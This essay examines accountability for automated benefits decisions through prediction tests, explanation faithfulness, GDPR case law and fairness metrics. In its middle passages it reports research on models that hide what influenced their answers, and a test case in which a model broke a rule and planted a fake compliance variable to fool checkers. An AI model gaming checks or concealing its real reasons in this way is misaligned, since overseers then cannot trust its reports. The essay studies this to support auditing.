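The equal split matters because the system lets 95% of the agency's claims through. If the claims were drawn at random from the whole caseload, a reader who understood nothing and always answered "paid" would be right about 95% of the time.

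Suppose that for a first trial the agency recruits a mixture of readers, with these invented results:

| Readers | Correct before | Correct after | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 claimants | 52% | 73% | 21 |
| 15 advisers | 62% | 86% | 24 |
| 15 caseworkers | 70% | 88% | 18 |
| All 50 | 60% | 81% | 21 |

The combined result passes, but the claimants, for whom the agency wrote the rulebook, miss the 80% mark. An agency that didn't specify the audience could pass easily by recruiting mostly caseworkers. The next trial should use 50 claimants, including people who struggle with forms or do not use the internet.

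The pass mark requires both a minimum final score and a minimum gain because either can mislead on its own. Readers who improve from 30% to 50% have gained a lot but still do no better than a coin toss. Readers may also reach a high final score only because they were already familiar with the rules. In that case the agency could reasonably waive the minimum gain, since the system is legible even if the rulebook added little.

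Fifty readers give a fairly rough measurement. If individual gains have a standard deviation of 20 points (two claims out of ten), the 95% confidence interval around a gain of 21 points runs from about 15 to 27. Some of the gain may come from thinking about the same claims twice. A comparison group that reads an unrelated leaflet between its two attempts would show how much.

Being able to predict a system's output also doesn't mean being able to judge it well. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) in which people who saw a simple, clear model could predict its output better but did not make better decisions with its help. Similarly, a claimant might correctly predict that the agency will stop her payment without knowing whether it should. The test also doesn't show whether the reasons in a particular letter are true, which must be tested separately.

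### Keeping the requirement honest

A rulebook that passes the test can become inaccurate within months, so the agency should repeat the test every year and whenever the change log records a change that affects more than, say, 1% of claims. Auditors could also run a few of the rulebook's own examples through the live system each month, which would take little effort and reveal discrepancies sooner.

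Officials often object that applicants will exploit a published rule, but that risk depends on what the rule measures. If payment stops after 12 weeks abroad, a claimant who comes home after 11 has complied with the rule. If the model flags people who apply late at night, an ineligible applicant can avoid the flag by applying at noon. Publishing the conditions of entitlement is therefore much safer than publishing the indirect signs the model uses to guess at them. The agency could withhold some of those signs, publicly explain why, and show them to an auditor. But honest claimants cannot predict a decision that depends on a secret sign, so the more the agency withholds, the harder the prediction test becomes to pass. The agency might reasonably use secret signs to choose which claims a caseworker reviews, but stop payments only under published rules.

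The agency could also measure gaming instead of assuming it. Its system misses 500 ineligible claims among the 95,000 it doesn't flag, about 0.5%. If publication raised that number by half, a random check of 2,000 unflagged claims would find about 16 ineligible ones instead of 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To detect the increase reliably, the agency would have to check roughly 15,000 unflagged claims before publication and another 15,000 after. Few agencies could afford that, so people who say confidently that publication does or doesn't increase gaming usually have little evidence.

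Suppliers may object that the details are trade secrets. The prediction test avoids much of this objection because it needs the system's decisions, not its code. A supplier may still prefer to keep error rates and version numbers private. Article 13 will require providers to give deployers accuracy figures, but it does not require deployers to publish them. The agency therefore has to negotiate a right of publication into the purchase contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

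## Giving reasons for a decision and testing whether they are true

A rulebook can help a claimant predict what the agency will do, but once her payment has stopped she needs to know why. The statement of reasons she receives can be false in two ways. First, it may cite something that did not produce the decision. Tests of faithfulness, the degree to which a stated reason matches what produced the output, detect this error. They do not detect the second, in which the statement accurately describes what the system did with an incorrect record.

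### Four explanations of one flag

Suppose the invented agency scored claims with a formula short enough to work out by hand (all figures are illustrative):

score = 2 × late reports + 3 × income discrepancy − years on record

The discrepancy is the gap, in hundreds of euros, between the income a claimant reported and the income her employer reported. The system flags any score of 7 or more. One claimant has two late reports, a discrepancy of €200 and one year on record. She scores 4 + 6 − 1 = 9, so the system flags her and her payment stops.

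The agency could show her this calculation. A model simple enough to read needs no separate explanation, and the reason is faithful because the letter shows the same calculation that stopped her payment. This works only for small models, since few claimants could follow a formula with 200 terms.

For more complex models, the agency could use feature attribution, which gives each factor a share of the result. A common version uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. The method starts from a comparison case, here an average claimant with a score of −0.5. It replaces the average values with the real claimant's values one at a time, records how far the score moves at each step, and averages each factor's effect over every possible order. In a formula that only adds and subtracts, the order makes no difference.

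| Factor | This claimant | Average claimant | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late reports | 2 | 0.5 | 2 × 1.5 | 3 |
| Income discrepancy | 2 | 0.5 | 3 × 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Years on record | 1 | 3 | −1 × −2 | 2 |
| Total | | | | 9.5 |

The contributions add up to the difference between −0.5 and 9. They depend on two choices that the letter might not mention, so they are less objective than they look. The first choice is the comparison case. If the agency compared her with a flagged claimant who had three late reports, a discrepancy of €100 and one year on record, the contributions would be −2, 3 and 0, and her late reports would seem to count in her favour. The second choice is whether to explain the score or the flag. If the agency explained the flag, the late reports and the discrepancy would each receive half the responsibility and the years on record none, because, starting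 from the average claimant, those two factors together are just enough to reach 7 and no other pair is.

The agency could also give the claimant a counterfactual explanation, such as that she would have scored 6 with a discrepancy of €100, or 5 with no late reports. With one late report she would have scored 7, which the system still flags. Pamuk notes that counterfactuals are easier to get from a complex model than reliable information about every variable, and that they do not require access to the model or its data. But several counterfactuals can be correct at once, and some of the best-performing methods produce only one. This is partly why she worries about the power of whoever selects it.

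Finally, a language model could write the reasons. If the formula made the decision, the agency can check the letter against the formula. But if the language model read the file and recommended stopping the payment, its explanation is another output of the same model, and the agency has no formula to check it against. A sentence such as "your reporting pattern raised concerns" would sound reasonable whatever the cause was.

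### A faithful reason can rest on a wrong record

Suppose the claimant correctly reported €1,200 for March, but her employer's software sent the agency a €200 overtime payment twice. Her true discrepancy is zero, and her score should be 3.

The explanations are still faithful, because the system did use the €200. The Shapley values correctly identify the discrepancy as the largest contribution, and the counterfactuals are correct that a smaller discrepancy, or no late reports, would have prevented the flag. But neither shows that the discrepancy is a data error. The second counterfactual could even mislead her, since she might conclude that her lateness was to blame and never look at the income figures.

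The formula does not reveal the error either, unless the letter also shows where its inputs came from. The agency could add one sentence: "Your employer reported €1,400 for March, and you reported €1,200." She could then check the figures against her payslip. A statement of reasons should therefore include the recorded facts and their sources, however the agency explains its decision.

### Change a factor and see whether the result moves

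The simplest test of faithfulness is to change the factor that a letter cites and run the case again. Suppose the agency's letter cited only the claimant's short time on record. Raising it from one year to the average, which is three years, gives a score of 7, so the system still flags her. Changing either of the other two factors to its average clears the flag. The letter therefore cited a factor that did affect the score but left out the two more important ones.

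The test can also miss real influences. A claimant with four late reports, a discrepancy of €300 and one year on record scores 16. Removing only her late reports lowers the score to 8, and removing only the discrepancy lowers it to 7. Neither change clears the flag, although both factors raise her score. A tester should check the score as well as the flag, and change factors together.

Testing only what a letter cites will not reveal what it omits. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for omitted influences in seven language models that made hiring, loan and university admission decisions:

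1. A language model reads a small sample of the files and proposes factors that might affect the decision.
2. For each factor, it writes two versions of many files, one that emphasises the factor and one that removes or reverses it.
3. The model under test decides both versions. A factor counts as an influence if it changes decisions in one direction significantly more often than in the other.
4. Another model reads the reasoning in the cases where the decision changed. If the reasoning cites the factor in no more than 30% of them, the researchers classify it as an unstated influence.

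Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In its reasoning, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem when rejecting the first and as acceptable when approving the second. Across 2,500 applications, it approved those that mentioned a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

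To check that the method works, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain factors. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden influences and flagged none of the 40 cases where the model stated the influence openly. But it can find only factors that a person or a model has proposed for testing, and a factor the model left unmentioned may still be legitimate. An effect of 3.7 points also changes few decisions, so finding one across thousands of files does not show that the factor decided a particular claimant's case. To show that, the agency would have to change the factor in her own file and rerun the model, several times if its answers differ between runs.

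### Plant an influence and see whether the model reports it

Researchers can also add an influence themselves, so they know what the explanation should contain. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. He then asked the questions again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and another language model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence.

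It did so in 69.7% of cases overall, but the figure ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Larger models were not consistently better. The type of hint also mattered:

| What the hint claimed | Share of switched answers where the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
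| The question's metadata contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The two influences that models' explanations left out most often have counterparts in a benefits claimant's file, which may contain an earlier decision against her or a caseworker's opinion that she is dishonest. An agency could add such notes to test files and check whether they change the recommendation without appearing in the stated reasons.

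According to Young, an earlier study by Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%. The higher figure does not show that reasoning became more faithful in a year, because his hints were more explicit, his judge may have been more lenient, and the model may have changed. Even within his study, a second way of classifying the same cases raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. A supplier that advertises a faithfulness rate should have to disclose the hints and the judge used to measure it.

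A person who reads only a model's final answer may also miss what it wrote while reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found a similar gap in 10,506 cases where models had followed a hint. In 55.4% of cases the hint appeared only in the reasoning, in 0.5% only in the answer, and in 11.8% in neither.

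Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. That may be too strong, since the prompts asked for an answer to a multiple-choice question, not an account of everything that affected the answer. Still, an agency that drafts its letters from the model's final answer would lose much of what the reasoning contained. The agency should at least keep the reasoning in the case file so a reviewer can compare it with the letter.

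### Can a reader use the explanation to predict the next case?

A more favourable picture comes from testing what explanations reveal instead of what they leave out. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, apply to individual explanations much the same idea as the prediction test for a rulebook. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They measure this by the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

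gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25%.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly drawn from real data on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. Five other language models acted as observers. Every model's explanations helped the observers, with gains between 11% and 37%. They helped more than explanations a different model wrote for the same answer, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that a model's account of its own decision contains some information that an outsider could not supply.

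However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it steered the car into the men.

These results are compatible with the less favourable ones, since an explanation can be useful on average and still omit an influence that matters. An agency needs more than usefulness on average. For illustration, if 7% of its letters were seriously misleading, roughly the rate for the strongest models in the study, 350 of its 5,000 flagged claimants a year would receive one. The observers were language models, so the study does not show how much a claimant would learn from the same text.

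### Reading the model's internal activity

If written reasons are unreliable, an institution might hope to read the model's internal calculations directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's method for translating these calculations into text. One copy of a language model turns the numbers inside the model into a description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The two train together until the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, although they became more informative as it went on.

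The method can find things that the written reasoning omits, including false signs of compliance that an auditor of a decision system would want to catch. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview broke a rule against using Python scripts and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True" to its code. Its written reasoning did not mention anyone who might check the work, but the translated activity included "compliance marker to signal to potential checkers".

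According to The Decoder, the translations are right about general topics about 64% of the time, but right about specific quotations and numbers only 24% of the time. An agency therefore could not copy them into a letter to a claimant, who needs the exact amount and record. They are more useful as leads. If a translation suggests that nationality influenced a recommendation, an investigator can change the nationality in the file and see whether the recommendation changes.

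In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, announced that it had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that translating internal activity into text is proving feasible and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. It also worries that models' written reasoning will become less informative, because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains.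 An institution that buys a complex model now should not count on getting a full explanation of the model's decisions later.

### What EU law requires of a reason

The leading European judgment arose after an operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

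The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice interpreted this as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, however complex the system is, and must let the person understand which of their data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement.

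The words "actually applied" seem to make faithfulness a legal requirement. A plausible account of a calculation that the company did not use would not be enough. The Court of Justice held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the actual result if this differed from the one it had given the customer. But the judgment sets no test of faithfulness and no standard for passing one. An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed giving the customer the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. The Court of Justice did not adopt this list, and it directed that other people's data should go to the authority or court first.

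The judgment allows the national court to accept a counterfactual as sufficient. In the worked example, the agency might therefore comply by telling the claimant that a discrepancy of €100 would have changed the result, without revealing the duplicated overtime payment. To find the duplicate, she would need to use a separate right under the same article of the GDPR, which lets people see their personal data and check that they are correct. An agency could easily satisfy both rights in one letter.

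Dun & Bradstreet also argued that it did not have to disclose more because the information was a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that a company making this claim must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out blanket exclusions like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

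The invented agency stops payments as soon as its system flags a claim, so this right appears to clearly cover its decisions. If a caseworker made the final decision, the agency might argue that the processing was no longer solely automated.

### Should institutions use only models that people can read?

Since explanations of complex models often fail, an institution could avoid using such models for serious decisions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has made the best-known case for this. If an explanation always matched a complex model, it would be equivalent to that model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person who receives it can't tell whether it is wrong in hers. An agency that uses a readable model doesn't need a separate explanation that might differ from the model.

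The usual objection to readable models is that they make more mistakes. Pamuk, who does not defend opaque systems, accepts that more accurate and sophisticated algorithms are also more opaque. Suppose the invented agency replaced its model with a readable one that also flagged 5,000 claims but caught only 1,350 ineligible ones instead of 1,500 (illustrative figures). Another 150 eligible people would lose their payments each year.

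That reply assumes that a model the agency can explain would be less accurate, which may not be true. Rudin disputes that such models are generally less accurate when the data consist of well-defined facts, such as dates and amounts, as many benefits records do. The agency can test this for its own claims by building both kinds of model from the same past claims and comparing their accuracy on claims that were not used to build either. If the difference is small, the agency has little reason to choose the model it cannot explain.

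A stronger reply is that some evidence does not fit into a short formula. A medical report or a letter from a landlord may matter a great deal, and a language model can read thousands of them. But the agency could use the model only to extract facts, such as the date a tenancy began, and then apply a readable rule to those facts to make the decision. The claimant would see the extracted date next to the document it came from, and could correct it. Where a judgement is hard to reduce to a rule, such as whether two people live together as a couple, a caseworker would still have to decide and give her own reasons.

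A readable rule can still be wrong, as Robodebt's simple averaging was, but it is easier to examine, and the agency can give each claimant the calculation it actually used. For decisions that stop a payment, it therefore seems reasonable to start with a readable model and require anyone who wants a more complex one to show, using the agency's own claims data, how many wrongful stops it would prevent.

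## Setting a fairness requirement

Even a readable model can wrongly stop payments more often in one group of claimants than in another. A requirement that forbids this must specify which error to count, because a system can treat two groups identically by one measure and very differently by another. Comparing groups also misses cases where similar people get different results by chance or where many institutions repeat one system's mistakes.

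### One system, two groups

Suppose the invented agency's claimants belong to two groups (all figures are illustrative).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Ineligible claims | 1,200 | 800 |
| Flagged claims | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 900 | 600 |
| Wrongly flagged | 2,100 | 1,400 |
| Precision | 30% | 30% |
| Recall | 75% | 75% |
| False-positive rate | 2.7% | 7.3% |

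The agency can truthfully say that its flags are equally reliable in both groups and catch the same share of ineligible claims in each. Yet an eligible claimant in group B is 2.7 times as likely to lose her payment as one in the other group.

COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending, caused the same dispute. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated high-risk. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims could be true. If the rating was equally reliable for both groups, some gap in error rates was unavoidable, because 51% of black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants.

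To see why, suppose a group has N claims and a share p of them is ineligible. Let r be the recall and v the precision.

1. The system correctly flags rpN claims.
2. These are a share v of all its flags, so it flags rpN/v claims in total.
3. The wrong flags are the remainder, rpN(1 − v)/v.
4. Dividing by the (1 − p)N eligible claims gives the false-positive rate:

false-positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × r

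With v at 0.3 and r at 0.75, the last two factors multiply to 1.75 in both groups. The first factor is 0.0152 in group A, where 1.5% of claims are ineligible, and 0.0417 in group B, where 4% are, so the false-positive rates must differ. They could be equal only if the system flagged no eligible claims or caught no ineligible ones.

The agency can equalise the false-positive rates only by giving up something else. If it lowered group B's rate to group A's and kept precision at 30%, it would catch only 27% of group B's ineligible claims. To keep catching 75% of them at that lower rate, it would need a better model, one whose flags in group B were right 54% of the time. It could instead raise group A's rate by wrongly stopping about 3,600 more payments in that group, but this would help nobody. If it set a separate threshold for group B, two claimants with the same score could get different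 results because of their group, which discrimination law may forbid.

The formula also takes the base rates (the values of p) as given. If officials have investigated group B more often, that may account for part of its higher recorded rate.

### Matching the measure to the harm

Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The choice of fairness measure should therefore depend on how being flagged affects people.

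| Measure to equalise | Group A | Group B | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 30% | 30% | Officials treat every flag as equally strong evidence |
| Recall | 75% | 75% | A flag brings help, so the harm lies in missing someone |
| False-positive rate | 2.7% | 7.3% | A flag takes something from people who did nothing wrong |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 2.6% | 7.0% | The concern is the total burden on a community |
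| Share flagged | 3.8% | 10% | A flag does harm even when it is right, or the law requires equal selection |

The false-positive rate suits the invented agency because a flag stops a payment. Chouldechova shows that multiplying the difference in false-positive rates by the size of the penalty gives a measure of harm. If a wrongly stopped payment costs a claimant €1,000, an eligible person in group A can expect to lose €27 on average and one in group B €73. If the agency kept paying while it checked, so that a wrong flag cost only €50 in time and paperwork, the difference would fall from €46 to about €2 without any change to the model. However, the agency would pay some ineligible claimants for longer.

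A requirement also has to specify how large a gap is acceptable. American employment regulators use the "four-fifths rule", under which a group's selection rate may prompt an investigation if it is less than 80% of the most-selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. The rule works poorly when the harm is rare. The invented agency leaves 96% of group A's claims and 90% of group B's unflagged, a ratio of 0.94, which passes easily. But it flags group A's claims at only 38% of the rate for group B's.

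Averages over many decisions can also hide gaps. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4 million job applications that the vendor pymetrics screened with models based on how applicants played online games. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But 10.6% of individual positions failed the rule for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

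### Like cases, different answers

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular person. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which concerns medical diagnosis, distinguishes this disagreement from error, because a prediction can be correct even when an equally valid model would have given a different one.

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) measured such disagreement for RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Using records of about 17,500 releases, they built 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups. Two models picked at random agreed about a person 91% of the time. But for about 30% of people, at least one model disagreed with the others, mostly because the person's score was near the threshold.

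Correcting a gap between groups may make individual results more or less arbitrary. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites research which found that group fairness requirements can make them more arbitrary, and that people consider this unfair. Singh and Castillo suggest that the requirement may have helped in their case by excluding some models that would have disagreed. An agency should therefore measure disagreement among models again after correcting a gap.

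Their remedy gives each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with their basic scoring models, this lowered the false-positive rate from 43% to 28% but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. The invented agency could adopt a similar rule and stop a payment only when ten equally accurate models all flag the claim. Suppose the models agreed on 4,000 of the 5,000 claims it now flags, and 200 of the other 1,000 were ineligible. The rule would spare 800 eligible people a stopped payment and miss 200 more ineligible claims.

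If a caseworker makes the final decision, she might cancel out the disagreement between models or pass it on. An agency could find out which by copying the design of *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions that randomly showed reviewers the score from one of two equally accurate models.

A language model can also give different answers about the same case, because it usually chooses its words partly at random and the order of the material may affect its answer. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked each language model to choose between pairs of job applicants 20 times per pair, swapping the applicants' order in half of the runs. The researchers could average the answers, but an employer that asks once gets only one. If a model recommends stopping a payment in 80% of runs on the same file, two runs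 will agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

Turning off the randomness would make the answer repeatable without making a close case any clearer. The agency would learn more by running the file several times with the documents in different orders. If the answers differed, it could send the file to a caseworker.

### When many institutions share one system

If an employer rejects an applicant for an arbitrary reason, the applicant can try another employer, but one that uses the same system may reject them for the same reason. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman warned in 2022 that shared systems could exclude the same people everywhere, even if those people did not share a race, sex or other social group.

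Suppose three agencies serve the same 98,000 eligible people, and each wrongly flags 3,500 of them and stops their payments (illustrative figures). The agencies make 10,500 wrong flags in total. If their errors are independent, only four or five people would lose all three payments, but if the agencies share one system and the same data, 3,500 people would. Each agency's false-positive rate is the same in both cases, so no agency would discover the problem by checking only its own results.

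Bommasani and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern in the pymetrics data. Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. If each position had independently rejected the average share of applicants, about 42%, the figure would have been roughly 3%. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, also more than chance would produce. For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment with 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, where repeated rejections were about as common as chance predicts.

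That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of sharing a vendor. The earlier experiment used equally appealing applications. Real applicants differ in their qualifications, so even employers deciding independently would repeatedly reject a poorly qualified one. The data therefore show that rejections cluster on the same people, but not how many of those rejections were mistakes.

Using different suppliers may not solve the problem. Bone and colleagues tested ten language models from different developers before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The share of candidates whom all ten models rejected rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after. Post-training also made the models better at matching applicants' skills to the job, so some of this agreement reflects better judgement. But post-training made them less likely to choose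 older applicants. The share rejected by every model also varied across demographic groups, from 12.2% to 21.7%.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that shared systems exclude more people. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job however many algorithms the employers use. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many. The first argument works well for hiring, but they accept that it does not hold where everyone above a fixed score succeeds. Benefits work more like that, because an agency should pay every eligible claimant, and paying one does not prevent it from paying another. Shared systems could therefore still exclude more people from benefits.

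### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam made an unusually serious attempt to build a fair system. Its Smart Check model was meant to decide which welfare applications needed investigation, which could involve demands for bank statements and visits to applicants' homes. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a readable model that used 15 facts about each applicant, none of them nationality or gender. The original version produced these results:

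| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False-positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse by most of these measures, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This choice made the problem look smaller, because non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged by the city's measure, but 70% more likely among people whose applications did not merit investigation.

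To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. It did the reverse among cases that had not merited investigation. In tests, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, as did the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often flags were wrong.

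In 2023 the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), it also flagged more applications than caseworkers had and was no better at finding those that deserved investigation. The account on the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. In it, the model appeared to outperform the old method and wrong flags fell, but the bias analysis was inconclusive.

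Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of recipients. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the low threshold would not explain why the bias reversed. Chance may partly explain the reversal, since each group had few wrong flags among the 1,600 applications.

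The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. It then went back to relying on caseworkers, who would have failed the same standard of certainty, since the city's own analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

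The model's entry, *Researchworthiness*, in the Dutch Algorithm Register lists it as out of use. The entry still includes the city's pre-pilot claim that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process does, but gives no pilot results.

### A fair score and an unfair policy

Some of Smart Check's critics thought no correction could make it acceptable. The Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city in March 2022 to abandon it. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing every applicant's personal data to find them was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

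The essay *algorithmic fairness category error* objects more generally that research on algorithmic fairness has concentrated on whether a risk score treats some people worse than others, rather than on whether the state gives each person what it owes them. The invented agency could satisfy a purely comparative requirement by raising group A's false-positive rate to 7.3%. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that preventing discrimination means addressing its deeper causes, and that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

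Defenders of Smart Check reply that the unfairness continued after the project ended. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on it, points out that going back to caseworkers was also a decision, and that their process is biased too. The city had measured that bias only because it was building a model to compare with the caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, was not surprised by the bias, since the council had always said the existing process was discriminatory.

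This reply is a good reason to apply the same fairness test to officials, but it does not answer the council's objection that the checks were out of proportion to the problem, which no comparison between groups can settle. The agency should have to justify the policy before it measures the score, and the requirement should limit how often members of any group are wrongly stopped, as well as the gap between groups.

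### A fairness requirement for the invented agency

The agency might adopt the following terms. All the figures are illustrative.

| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Measure | The share of eligible claimants whose payments the agency wrongly stops, calculated separately for each benefit |
| Groups | Sex, age, nationality, disability and parenthood, and combinations of two, such as women without citizenship |
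| Tolerance | The highest and lowest group rates differ by no more than 2 percentage points, and no group's rate exceeds 4% |
| Like cases | A payment stops only if ten equally accurate models all flag the claim; a caseworker decides where they disagree |
| Shared systems | The supplier names the other public bodies that use its model, and the agency does not treat another body's flag as evidence |
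| Who chose | The minister sets these terms and publishes the reasons before any pilot, after hearing from claimants and the legislature |

The combinations address de Zwart's warning that a correction for migrants in general might leave migrant women worse off. Each combination is smaller than the groups it comes from, so auditors will need larger samples to check it. The agency must also know who belongs to each group. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the number of people affected.

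The invented agency's current system fails both parts of the tolerance, with a gap of 4.6 points and a rate of 7.3% in group B. If precision stayed at 30%, lowering group B's rate to 4% would spare 632 eligible people a year from being flagged and let through another 271 ineligible claims. The number of additional ineligible claims would probably be lower, because precision usually rises when an agency flags only the highest scores.

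Whether that trade-off is worthwhile is a political question, so the requirement should name the person who decided it. Amsterdam's city council learned of Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin, after officials had spent years on it and chosen how to measure fairness.

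## Building a route of challenge

An agency that meets its fairness requirement will still stop some payments wrongly. The terms suggested for the invented agency would allow this at a rate of up to 4% in any group, and the people affected need a way to have the decision reversed. An appeal form alone is not enough, because a claimant may never learn that a machine flagged her or may be unable to see the record behind the flag. She may also win her appeal and then lose her payment again the next month because of the same error.

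### What a person can challenge

A claimant can dispute a fact, an inference, a rule, or the use of the system at all. Each kind of dispute needs different evidence and a different person to correct the problem.

| What she disputes | Example from the invented agency | Useful evidence | Who can put it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | Her employer's software sent a €200 overtime payment twice | A payslip | A caseworker |
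| An inference | The €200 was real, but it refunded her travel costs, so she hid no income | Her explanation, with a receipt if she has one | A reviewer who may depart from the score |
| A rule | Each €100 of discrepancy adds 3 points, whatever caused it | The statute, and figures on how often the rule misfires | The minister, the legislature or a court |
| The use of the system | No machine should stop a payment before a person has looked at the case | The law on automated decisions, and the system's error rates | The same bodies, or a data protection regulator |

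Many appeal procedures can only correct errors in the record. A caseworker can delete a duplicated payment, but if a claimant argues that a rule is unreasonable, the caseworker can only confirm that the system applied it. Claimants should be able to describe the problem in their own words, and trained staff should work out who has the power to fix it.

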